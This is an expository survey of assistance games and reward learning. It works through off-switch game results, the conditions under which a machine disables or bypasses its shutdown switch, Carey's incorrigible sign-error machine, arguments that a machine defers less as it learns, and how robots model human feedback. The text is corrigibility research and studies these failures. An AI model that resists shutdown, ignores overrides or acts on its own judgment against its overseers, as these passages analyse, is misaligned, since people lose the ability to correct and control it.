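This is good evidence against the objection, at least for Minecraft. A human model based on five people was accurate enough to produce an assistant that helped 16 others. However, the researchers gave every participant a complete plan of the house, so the goal was fixed and the participant knew it exactly. People who want a real house usually start with a vague idea of it and change it during construction.

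### From blocks to conversations

Laidlaw and colleagues also outline how an assistance game could replace RLHF for chatbots. The messages would be the actions, and θ would be a written description of a task that the user knows and the chatbot doesn't. One language model would play the user, and another would read the task description at the end and judge whether the chatbot had accomplished the task. In RLHF, people usually compare single replies, so a chatbot gains little by asking a question that only helps three messages later. In the assistance game, its reward would depend on the whole conversation. For a coding assistant, θ could be a set of tests, some hidden from the user. The assistant would then have a reason to look for bugs that the user would never notice, and less reason to make faulty code look finished.

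In this design, the human model is a language model, and simulated users may be more patient or explicit than real ones. The judge is also a learned source of reward, with errors that training can exploit. A chatbot could also learn when questions tend to be useful without keeping track of what it doesn't know, because training rewards its behavior, not the reasoning behind it. It would need something like AssistanceZero's separate output for its beliefs about the house, which a developer can read at any step.

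Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) argue in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* that even a slight error in the inferred reward can lead an assistant to do harm. Instead of inferring a reward, their assistant tries to increase the person's empowerment, a measure of how much the person's actions can influence what happens over the following steps. In Alice's kitchen, such a robot might clear the counter and set out the mixing bowl, which would help with any of the three pies. It would have no basis for choosing a filling, so Alice would have to choose one herself. Several of the same researchers have since applied the idea to language models in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*.

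## Whether uncertainty about human wants makes a machine accept being switched off

The robot in the pie example asks Alice about the filling because her answer is worth more than the trouble of asking. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the same reasoning to a person who may want to turn a machine off. This argument is the main safety case for CIRL.

One worry about machines with fixed goals is that they could resist being switched off even without a survival instinct because, in Russell's phrase, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". If a robot is certain that it should deliver the coffee, and somebody might switch it off on the way, it does better by disabling the switch first.

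### Act, stop or ask

In the off-switch game, the machine is considering an act and has three moves. It can act at once, which includes disabling the switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the act and wait for the person to allow it or switch the machine off. The argument has four premises:

1. The machine's only aim is to maximise the person's reward.
2. The machine doesn't know whether the act would be good or bad for the person.
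3. The person does know, and allows the act only if it is good.
4. Waiting costs nothing.

Waiting is therefore never worse than the other two moves, and it is strictly better whenever the act could turn out good or bad. Suppose the act is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

| Move | Average value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
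| Let the person decide | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

The person blocks the act when it is bad and lets it through when it is good, so waiting is worth 4 more than the next best move. The advantage shrinks as the machine becomes more confident. If the act is good with probability 0.99, acting at once is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9.

The argument fails if the switch tells the machine nothing about the act. If lightning tripped the switch half the time, waiting would be worth only half of 2, and the machine should disable the switch. The argument also fails if the machine is certain of the act's value. A machine that is sure the act is worth 10 expects to gain nothing from waiting, and to lose something if the person might press the switch by mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that for such a machine, waiting is a best move only if the person never errs.

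Russell based a research programme on this reasoning in *Human Compatible* (2019), and restates its three principles in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. A machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, it should start out uncertain about what they are, and it should treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) starts from these ideas and gives the conditions for deference: the machine's uncertainty is calibrated, human decisions carry information, and the machine has no better source of that information. But as *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out, the off-switch result assumes a machine that is already trying to maximise a person's utility, and nobody has solved the problem of building one.

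### When the person makes mistakes

Suppose the person gives the wrong answer with probability p, whether the act is good or bad. Letting the person decide is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − p) − 0.4 × 10 × p = 6 − 10p

With p = 0.1, waiting is worth 5, so the machine still waits. With p = 0.4, waiting is worth 2, the same as acting at once, and with any higher p the machine acts on its own. When the possible gain and loss are the same size, a machine that would otherwise act defers only if the person errs less often than the machine would by following its own guess. A machine that is 60% sure defers if the person errs in fewer than 40% of cases, and a machine that is 99% sure defers only if the person errs in fewer than 1%.

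People would sometimes want a machine not to let someone switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

They also consider a person who follows the noisy-choice rule and so errs less when more is at stake. With β = 0.1, the person misjudges an act worth +10 or −10 about 27% of the time, and the machine waits for the person to decide. If the act is worth only +1 or −1, the error rate is about 48%, and the machine acts. It therefore leaves large decisions to the person and makes small ones itself. This is sensible if people are more reliable when the stakes are high, but large decisions are often the hardest to judge.

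When the machine's estimate of the act's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive to wait is

σ² · s − |μ| · c

Here s is the average rate at which the person's chance of allowing the act rises with its value, and c is the chance that the person overrules the machine's guess. The first term is what the machine gains because the person's decisions depend on the act's value. The second is what it would expect to lose if the switch went off at random.

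In simulations, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty (σ²) matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty gave it a stronger incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. Designers therefore can't simply make σ² as large as possible.

Even rare misleading answers can stop a confident machine from deferring to a person. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, describes a robot deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. It thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with all values equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking Alice first is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right. But her answer may be misleading because the line is bad, or because she is lying or deceiving herself. If this happens with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so an error rate of just over 1.2% is enough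 to make the robot book without asking.

The robot would still be willing to hear her answer, because free information can't make its decision worse on average. But with an error rate of 2%, it would book the hotel whatever she said. Neth therefore distinguishes learning from deferring, which means doing what the person decides. Even the willingness to learn depends on how the machine makes decisions. A machine that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may avoid information because the information might be misleading.

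If the robot's prior is accurate, Alice loses very little when it doesn't ask. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from writing down the right reward function, and Neth argues that the right prior may be just as hard to write down. A bad prior also matters more when the act is irreversible, as in an example Neth borrows from Russell, where a plan to stop climate change turns the sky permanently orange.

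### Obedience against autonomy

A car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives these examples and studies how much reward a robot loses by always obeying. In the paper's model, a person gives a robot an order each round, and the robot either follows it or does something else. Obedience is the probability that the robot follows the order. The autonomy advantage is the average extra reward the robot earns compared with following every order.

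A robot can do better than a blindly obedient one only if it sometimes disobeys. Milli and colleagues study a robot that infers the person's reward parameters from their orders and acts on the posterior mean. They prove that, if its model is correct, this robot never does worse on average than the obedient one, and does better unless the person is perfectly rational. In simulations, robots that inferred the parameters obeyed less and less as they learned, until they followed only the orders that were best for the person. They learned more slowly from erratic people but gained more in the end, because those people made more mistakes for the robots to avoid.

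This result depends on the robot having a correct model. When the model lacked features that the person cared about, the robot disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient one. Suppose the coffee robot has only the candidates "hurry" and "care", and someone puts a lid on the cup. The coffee no longer spills at either speed, so both candidates favour going fast. If the person orders the robot to go slowly because the wheels are noisy, the robot treats the order as a mistake and goes fast. Extra, irrelevant features did much less harm. They made the robot more obedient, and it still reached the full advantage eventually.

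Milli and colleagues also propose a safeguard for a robot that uses the reward parameters that best explain its orders, without a prior. Such a robot should obey a first order whenever some reward function in its model makes that order the best choice. The robot therefore follows all of the first ten orders and checks how many it would have agreed with if each had been the only order it had seen. If it would often have disagreed, its model is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the safeguard when features were missing from the model, and just as well when none were. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should "err on the side of obedience".

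*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) also rejects a single rule for every case. It defines the problem relative to particular circumstances and allows a machine to encourage people to shut it down if its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe.

### An error in the reward function

A machine can be uncertain about what a person wants and still have no reason to listen to them. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows this with a game in which the person's parameter θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A safe act is worth 1. A risky act is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. In 10% of the machines, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus.

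A faulty machine calculates that the risky act is worth 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky act whatever the person orders. In 5% of games, the machine is faulty and θ is 1, and the person loses 50. This averages to a loss of 2.5 per game, more than the 2 a person can gain at best. An off switch doesn't help if the machine can ignore it. The machine still doesn't know θ, but it would choose the risky act for either value, so an order to shut down gives it no reason to change its decision.

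If programmers hard-code the machine to obey the switch, the person can order the safe act and shut down any machine that disobeys. The game is then worth 0.9 on average. But a faulty machine will bypass the switch if it can find a way. Carey considers two remedies. A large reward for shutting down makes even the sound machines shut down. A reward equal to what the machine expects to lose by shutting down makes it indifferent, so it will avoid the switch if doing so brings even the slightest benefit.

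Carey argues that an off switch shouldn't depend on a faultless prior and reward function, because people need it precisely when everything else has failed. This is Carey's answer to a possible defence of CIRL, that any method fails if the programmers make a serious enough mistake. The safeguard from Milli and colleagues can also fail, because a machine that can't distinguish two actions may predict the person's orders perfectly and still carry out the wrong action. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately and that the machine has no incentive to remove. Carey thinks such a system is feasible within CIRL.

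Two later proposals also separate the value of the off switch from the value of the task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a machine separate, ranked utilities, including one for keeping the switch working, and proves that they are enough to make it accept being switched off in a one-step version of the game. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown as a special case of an assistance game, but treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task.

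### When the machine has learned enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that a machine will defer less to people as it learns what they want. On his account, the machine defers because the person knows something it doesn't, but it could instead stay switched on, learn what the person knows, and act on that itself. Once it expects to learn nothing more, it treats the average of the goals it still considers possible as a fixed goal. It can foresee this from the start, so it has a reason to protect itself now. The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) sets out this argument and Russell's replies.

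Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged the gap. In their game, the machine's only source of information is the person's decision about the switch. They wrote that if it had another source, the machine might disable the switch, learn, and then decide. In the earlier example, waiting is worth 5 if the person errs 10% of the time. Disabling the switch, studying the person, and then judging the act with a 2% error rate would be worth 5.8.

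This would be good for the person too, provided the machine is learning the right thing. The machine in the blog post's example is learning only people's favourite colour, because it wants to fill the universe with paperclips of that colour. It has a reason to keep people around only until they tell it that the colour is red.

Russell replies that only a strange prior, giving zero probability to everything people actually want, could produce such a machine. A machine with a broad prior would approach the truth gradually, acting cautiously and asking permission as it learned. Staying on to observe is also an act, so the machine should ask permission for that too unless observing is certain to be harmless. If the machine ended up with a slightly wrong goal that still gave people 99.9% of the possible value, they would probably be far better off than through their own efforts.

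Yudkowsky answers that a machine stops learning when more evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. The average of the remaining possibilities may then be far from what people value. A machine that learned human values perfectly would be safe, but it still wouldn't let anyone correct it.

The blog post concludes that the disagreement depends on whether a machine can end up with a wrong model that no evidence would correct. Carey's sign error and the missing features in Milli's simulations show that it can. Russell's defence therefore works only if the machine's prior is broad enough to include what people want and the machine interprets the evidence correctly. Neither side has shown how likely designers are to meet both conditions.

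### When the machine knows more than the person

The original game assumes the person knows everything relevant about the act. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, including Russell, drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their example, an assistant writes code to delete files on a person's computer. Only the person knows whether the operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows whether the code is the older or newer type. All four combinations are equally likely.

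| Operating system | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and to agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The average over all cases is then 1. If the assistant instead runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code, the average rises to 1.75, the best the pair can achieve. The assistant therefore bypasses the off switch for older code, even though the person is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

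Giving the person more information can make the assistant ask less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always asks when the person sees only the first digit. When the person sees the full version number, the assistant runs one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. This happens partly because asking also gives the person information. In the first example, a person who knows the assistant's policy can infer from the question that the code is the newer type.

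The assistant can always defer without loss if the person already knows everything it knows, or if it can tell the person everything it has observed. But a capable assistant may know far more than a person has time to read, and a short message isn't always enough and can even make the assistant defer less.

Avoiding the switch increases the person's reward here, so it may seem harmless, but Garber and colleagues reply that the reward in the model may not capture everything the person cares about. They also keep the assumptions that asking carries no penalty and that the game has only one round. In the game with acts worth +10 or −10, the machine would stop asking a person who never makes mistakes if each question reduced the reward by more than 4. Over several rounds, being off would also prevent the machine from helping later.

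### What a reward model would need

A reward model fitted to comparisons usually gives an act a single score, and the policy treats that score as the act's true value, so the machine has nothing to learn from the person's decision to allow or stop the act. If the score is 2, acting is worth 2, and waiting for the decision is worth 2 times the probability that the person allows the act, which is at most 2.

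Training several reward models doesn't solve this if the program averages their scores. Suppose three out of five give the act +10 and two give it −10. The average is 2, so a policy trained on it favours acting, even though waiting would be worth 6 under the five separate scores. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that averaging changes nothing when the machine can't learn any more about the reward, but is a mistake when the person's reaction could show which score is right. Christiano's team used disagreement between reward models to choose questions during training, but still trained the policy to maximise the average.

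The machine would have an incentive to defer only if it kept its separate hypotheses about the reward until it chose an action. It would also need a model of humans that treats a press of the switch as evidence about the reward, and a planner that considers what the machine would do after each possible human response.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, build a small example of the problem. Their robot learns how much butter a person likes in risotto from comparisons between recipes, and keeps a posterior over whole utility functions. They find that the robot will refrain from disabling its off switch only if it is uncertain about the person's utility. For a large neural network, computing an exact posterior over the weights is infeasible, and a handful of reward models trained on the same comparisons instead may all make the same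 mistake.

A chatbot may still accept shutdown because its training rewarded it for doing so. *The Veto Variable* describes Christiano's suggestion that training which rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown could make deference stable. The off-switch theorem doesn't cover such a chatbot, because its deference would come from its training rewards and wouldn't require uncertainty about what people want.

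## What each approach assumes about how people reveal what they want

A robot can learn from being switched off only if it has a model of why people switch it off. It also needs a model of why people give the rankings, comparisons and demonstrations it learns from. Akrour, Wilson, Christiano and Hadfield-Menell each modelled people differently, so their machines could draw different conclusions from the same behaviour.

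### Four human models

| | Akrour | Wilson | Christiano | CIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the person does | ranks whole runs | picks one of two clips with the same start | picks one of two clips | acts in the shared task |
| What explains the choice | a utility over the situations in a run | a target policy | a reward function, summed over the clip | reward parameters θ |
| How errors arise | only when two runs are close in utility (2014 version) | mostly when both clips are about equally far from the target | mostly when the returns are close, plus 10% random answers | not at all in the original solution; by the noisy-choice rule in later ones |
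| Does the person allow for the machine's learning? | no | no | no | yes |
| What the machine does with the result | searches for a run with high utility | follows the most probable target policy | trains a policy to maximise the estimated reward | acts on its posterior and goes on learning |

The third and fourth rows matter most when someone picks an option that the machine had rated far worse. Akrour's and Wilson's machines then have to revise their estimates sharply, while Christiano's reward model treats the choice as probably a mistake. In CIRL, the person may have chosen the worse option on purpose to teach the robot something.

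### Feedback as a choice from a set of options

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats most kinds of feedback as choices a person makes from a set of options, even if nobody laid the options out. To use a choice as evidence of what the person wants, a designer has to specify the options the person had and the grounding, which is the robot behaviour that each option stands for.

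| Feedback | The person's options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | the two clips | the clip itself |
| Demonstration | every run the person could have performed | the run itself |
| Correction | every push the person could have given the robot | the robot's planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
| Switching off | press the switch or leave it alone | the run so far followed by standing still, or the run as planned |

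The noisy-choice rule then gives the probability of each option:

P(the person chooses c) = exp(β·R(ψ(c))) / the sum of exp(β·R(ψ(c′))) over all options c′

Here ψ(c) is the behaviour that option c stands for, and R is its return. If an option stands for several behaviours, the rule uses their average return.

Suppose the coffee robot is about to drive across a white rug, and the person switches it off. Driving on is worth 3 if the person doesn't mind coffee on the rug and −3 if they do, while standing still is worth 0. With β = 1, someone who doesn't mind presses the switch with probability 1/(1 + exp(3)), or about 0.05, and someone who minds presses it with probability of about 0.95. If the robot started out treating the two cases as equally likely, it now assigns a probability of about 95% to the person minding, and it can avoid the rug in future.

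The same method covers evidence that people give unintentionally. An untrodden carpet beside a worn path suggests that people have been avoiding the carpet. The method also helps a robot interpret instructions. A robot that stands still obeys "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so. The kind of feedback a person chooses can also be informative, because someone who switches a robot off has decided not to correct it.

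Each kind of feedback gives a probability for every candidate reward function, so a robot can combine several kinds by multiplying their probabilities, provided each piece of feedback depends only on the reward. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) still uses this framework, expressing six kinds of feedback in this form, including ratings and descriptions. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) also relies on it.

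Jeon and colleagues justify using the noisy-choice rule when little is known about a person. If the designer knows only that the person's choices come, on average, within some distance of the best, the rule is the most random pattern of choices that fits. A larger distance means a smaller β. But *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that someone who followed the rule exactly would need a perfect estimate of what every option is worth, which a person still learning the task doesn't have.

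Three of the four approaches fit this form fairly well. If β is so large that the person never errs, each choice becomes an inequality in which the chosen behaviour is worth at least as much as every alternative. Akrour's first method used such inequalities. Christiano's method and the versions of CIRL with an imperfect person use the rule itself.

Wilson's method fits this framework badly. The person chooses between two clips, which need no interpretation, but the method explains the choice by a policy rather than a reward. Jeon and colleagues group it with methods that look for a policy consistent with the comparisons and never recover a reward function. A designer could define the reward as closeness to the target policy, but this fails for other kinds of feedback, such as pressing an off switch. Suppose the robot follows the target exactly until the last two squares, where it cuts across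 the rug. Measured by position and speed, this run is far closer to the target than standing still would be, so the model can't explain why anyone would press the switch.

### A written reward function as evidence

A reward function that a designer writes by hand is also something a person does, so a machine can treat it as evidence too. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that designers choose a reward function because it produces good behaviour in the situations they have in mind:

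P(written reward, given the true reward) ∝ exp(β · average true return of the behaviour it produces in those situations)

Here β represents how good the designer is at writing reward functions. The options are all the reward functions the designer could have written, and each stands for the behaviour it would produce.

Suppose the coffee robot's designer wrote "hurry" while testing the robot with lids on the cups. Nothing spills from a cup with a lid, so the robot goes fast whether the designer writes "hurry" or "care". Because both rewards lead to the same behaviour, the designer could equally well have written either, whatever they truly wanted. The robot should therefore learn nothing about spills from the designer's choice of "hurry". If it gave each candidate for the true reward a probability of 0.5 before, it should still do so when somebody hands it an open cup.

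Uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot slow down, because the fast run is still worth 2 on average and the slow run 1.5. Asking the person would raise the average to 2.5, because the robot would then get 3 under "hurry" and 2 under "care". If the robot can't ask, it needs some other way to be careful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot sample reward functions from its posterior and plan for the worst of them.

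"Inverse Reward Design" tested this in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer's map contained only dirt, grass and a target, and the written reward favoured dirt over grass. The robot then had to cross a map in which 5% of the squares were lava. A robot that took the written reward literally often drove through the lava. A robot that treated the reward as evidence of what the designer wanted went round the lava, because it recognised that any value for lava would have produced the same behaviour on the designer's map.

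A second test simulated a reward that a robot can exploit. Two sensors gave matching readings of the terrain on the designer's map, but on the new map one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. The cautious robot went only to targets that both sensors registered as targets.

The method also worked when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements per square. It did worse when the designer's reward depended on a program that labeled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the program could label lava as the target.

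The same caution would make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava. The experiments used simulated designers, whose errors followed a simple pattern. Real designers, like those in Booth's Hungry Thirsty experiment, often write rewards that fail at the task itself. A robot that assumes its designer got the test situations right would learn the wrong thing from such a reward.

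### Christiano's method as a restricted CIRL game

Christiano and colleagues describe their method as an instance of CIRL in which the person can act only by stating preferences. This restricted version keeps much of the original game. Only the person knows the reward function, and the machine is supposed to maximise it without seeing its value. The machine also acts while it learns, so its behaviour affects which clips the person sees next, and the person's answers affect its later behaviour.

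The person can't help in any other way. They can't show the robot where the spare coffee is, push its arm aside or finish the job themselves. They can't even choose which clips to judge, since a program picks them.

A person who can only answer questions can still teach. In a CIRL game, they should choose the answers that will lead to the best behaviour, even if these differ from their honest opinion of the two clips. The contractors who rewarded progress towards overtaking in Enduro did something similar. A machine designed to expect teaching could treat such an answer as a hint about how to reach the goal. Christiano's reward model treats it as evidence that progress is valuable in itself, and this kind of misreading did harm in Pong.

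Christiano's method reduces the machine's role in the game even more than the person's. In CIRL, the robot plans with its whole posterior over the reward and may act in order to learn. Christiano's policy treats the estimated reward as the true one, and a separate rule chooses the questions, so the policy has no incentive to pause and ask, or to do something because the person's reaction would be informative. The person has no further role once training ends.

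The method thus has the rules of a CIRL game, but neither player follows the best strategy. The person is supposed to answer as if the machine weren't learning from the answers, and the machine acts as if it already knew everything about what the person wants.

### One walk across a park

Whether a machine should expect people to teach it depends on what happens when it is wrong. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a robot that watches someone walk to a goal and has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. The pavement is always allowed, and both routes are equally good.

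Suppose the person takes the pavement. Someone who is just walking would do this half the time when the grass is allowed and every time when it is forbidden. A robot that assumes the person is just walking, and that began with equal probabilities, now puts the chance that the grass is forbidden at 1/(1 + 0.5), or two thirds. But a person who wanted to teach the robot that the grass was allowed would have walked on it, so a robot that expects teaching concludes that the grass is certainly forbidden.

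Milli and Dragan call a robot literal if it assumes that the person is simply doing the task, and pedagogic if it assumes that the person is teaching. They use the same words for the two kinds of people. To see what the mistakes cost, say that a shortcut across the grass is worth 3 to the robot if it is allowed and −1 if it isn't, and that staying on the pavement is worth 0. After seeing the person on the pavement, the literal robot still takes the shortcut, because a one-third chance of 3 outweighs a two-thirds chance of −1. The pedagogic robot doesn't. Averaged over both possibilities, they earn:

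| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal person | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Pedagogic person | 1.00 | 1.50 |

The pedagogic robot does best with the right partner and worst with the wrong one. Milli and Dragan prove that this order holds in every game with a shared payoff, apart from ties. The proof has three steps:

1. The pedagogic robot is the best partner for a pedagogic person, so that pair does at least as well as a literal robot with the same person.
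2. A pedagogic person adapts to the literal robot, so they do at least as well with it as a literal person does.
3. The literal robot is the best partner for a literal person, so that pair does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with the same person.

It follows that a literal robot with a pedagogic person never does worse than a pedagogic robot with a literal person. It is therefore safer for a designer to wrongly assume that people aren't teaching the robot than to wrongly assume that they are.

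They then tested the robots on demonstrations that Mark Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people online. Each person moved through a grid to a goal worth 10 points. Tiles came in three colours, and each colour was either safe or subtracted 2 points per step, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned money only for their own points. The others learned that another person would watch their demonstration and then play on a different grid, and that they would earn money for that person's points too. These teachers tended to visit several safe colours and to walk in loops over safe tiles.

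The robots had to guess which of the eight reward functions was the true one. As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with people who were just playing than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot when people were teaching, the situation the pedagogic robot was designed for, although that difference was within the margin of error. The pedagogic robot had no advantage there even though its model of teachers came from cognitive science and its settings had been chosen to match these demonstrations.

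One reason is that some of the people asked to teach didn't do so as the pedagogic model predicts. The literal model better described 89.7% of the people who were just playing, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of the teachers. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mix of teachers, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot was still the more accurate of the two in this simulation, so real teachers must also have departed from the model in other ways.

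A half-and-half mixture of the two models predicted the teachers' actions much better than either model alone, but a robot that used it guessed the reward no more accurately. An action helps the robot infer the reward only if the model makes that action more likely under some reward functions than others. A model may predict most actions well but leave the robot guessing between rewards on the few ambiguous ones. A robot using a less predictive model may infer the reward correctly more often if that model favors the correct reward in those few cases.

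These results come from one small game, and they are stronger evidence against a particular model of teaching than against teaching itself. The literal robot did best when people taught it, as did the robots in the 2016 CIRL experiment and in Malik's simulated kitchens. Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach instead of having them read more into what people do.

### Trusting people too much or too little

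A robot can also misjudge how reliable people are. Suppose the person wants "care" from the coffee robot, and the robot starts with a probability of 0.5 on each candidate. The table shows the probability the robot gives "care" after one answer.

| β that the robot assumes | After the right answer | After a slip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| 5 | over 0.999 | 0.007 |

A robot that assumes a low β learns slowly but is little affected when the person makes a mistake, whereas with a high β, one mistake nearly rules out the true reward function. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) proves that the probability of a suboptimal choice under the true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows. It also proves that if the person makes no mistakes, the true reward function remains among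 the best explanations whatever β the robot assumes. The paper therefore recommends guessing low when β is unknown.

The paper's preferred solution is to measure β. The robot tells a person which reward function to pursue, watches the person's feedback, and chooses the β that best fits that feedback. In simulated grid worlds, about 20 pieces of feedback were enough for the robot to do nearly as well as one that knew the true β. The fitted β also helped with simulated people who were short-sighted or who paid attention only to the most intense moments, but not with people who were too optimistic about what would happen. In many of these cases, a robot with the correct model of the bias would have done much better.

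Seven people then gave both comparisons and demonstrations. The controls for demonstrations were deliberately slippery, so people made more mistakes when demonstrating. Fitting β separately for each kind of feedback improved learning from demonstrations, and helped most when the robot could choose which kind to ask for. People answered the comparisons almost perfectly, so learning from comparisons had little room to improve.

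The advice to guess a low β applies less well when the robot chooses its own questions, because a robot that distrusts the person can choose questions that are harder to answer, as in Akrour's 2014 experiment. Ghosal and colleagues found a related problem in a simulation where comparisons were far more reliable than the robot assumed. The wrong β led the robot to choose worse questions, and this mattered more than how it interpreted the answers.

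A misjudged β can also make a robot ask for the wrong kind of feedback. Jeon and colleagues had found that a robot learned most from demonstrations at first and from comparisons later, the order Ibarz and colleagues had chosen by hand. Ghosal and colleagues found that this depends on the person. Comparisons can be more informative from the start if the person is very erratic, because there are many more ways to go wrong when demonstrating than when choosing between two runs.

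### When some questions are harder than others

All of this assumes one β for each kind of feedback, but some comparisons are harder than others. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes two reasons a comparison can be hard. Two chatbot answers may be about equally good, or one may be much worse in a way that takes effort to notice, such as a false claim in a fluent paragraph. People split nearly evenly in both cases, so a model with a single β gives the answers about the same score even when one is much worse.

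Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. Suppose answers A, B and C are truly worth 2, 1 and 0. About 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C, because C's fault is obvious beside B but hard to see beside A. The majority prefers the better answer in every pair, yet if all three pairs are equally common, a reward model with one β ranks B above A. B's large win over C raises its score by more than its narrow loss to A lowers it. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would only make the wrong ranking more certain.

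Xing also examined votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers. The votes contained cycles, meaning that no single set of scores could fit the strengths of people's preferences, and the cycles were too large to be due to chance. Uneven attention would produce them, but differences in taste between voters might too.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give every comparison its own β. A language model estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the person's choice, and then

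β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k·(c − D)))

where c is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. One such bias appears in a famous puzzle about Linda, a former student activist. Most people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If a person prefers the biased answer, their choice gets a low β. If they avoid the trap, it gets a high one.

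The researchers built training data from about 29,000 test questions covering 29 biases and marked the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. A small language model answered correctly 42.4% of the time before training and about 1.7% of the time after training with a fixed β. When trained with a separate β for each comparison, it answered correctly 67.6% of the time.

A fixed β was unlikely to do well in this test, because lowering β equally for every answer doesn't change which answer the majority prefers, and the test was designed so that the majority was wrong. The new method's accuracy depended on how well the judge detected each bias. For the 21 biases that the judge detected more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four on which the judge was close to guessing, accuracy hardly rose. The preferences didn't come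 from people, so it isn't yet known how well the method finds bias in real answers. The method also relies on a language model to determine which human choices to discount, and Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism.

### Options the person never had

A robot can have the right β and still be wrong about what the person could have done. Suppose the coffee robot crosses the white rug and nobody presses the switch. If the robot assumes the person could have pressed it, the earlier calculation applies in reverse, and the robot becomes 95% sure that coffee on the rug is fine. But if the person was in another room, not pressing the switch was their only option, so the robot should have stayed at 50%.

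*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping caught their eye, and who never noticed a cheaper packet with more peanuts in it. If a robot assumes the shopper saw both packets, it concludes that the shopper likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

To find out which mistakes do the most harm, Freedman and colleagues simulated people demonstrating routes across four grids with lava. Each simulated person chose the best route from one set, while the robot assumed the choice came from a different set. The researchers measured regret, which is how much less return the robot earned than a robot that knew the correct set.

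| Who had the best route | How the sets differed | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| both | the robot's set was too small | 0.04 |
| both | the robot's set was too large | −0.04 |
| both | each had routes the other lacked | −0.001 |
| only the robot | the robot's set was too large | 0.23 |
| only the robot | each had routes the other lacked | 2.06 |

When the person had the best route available, the mistakes did almost no harm on average, and the first two rows cancel exactly. The last row is by far the worst, with regret as high as 24.7 in one case. In that row, the person has only bad routes to choose from and picks the least bad one. If every other route in the robot's set is better, the person appears to have chosen the longest route with the most lava. The robot then infers that the person likes lava and long journeys, when they dislike both.

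A realistic bias can cause similar trouble. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people tend to think of a goal as the place to stop. The best route avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The robot assumed that the person had considered and rejected this route, so it badly misjudged how much they minded lava.

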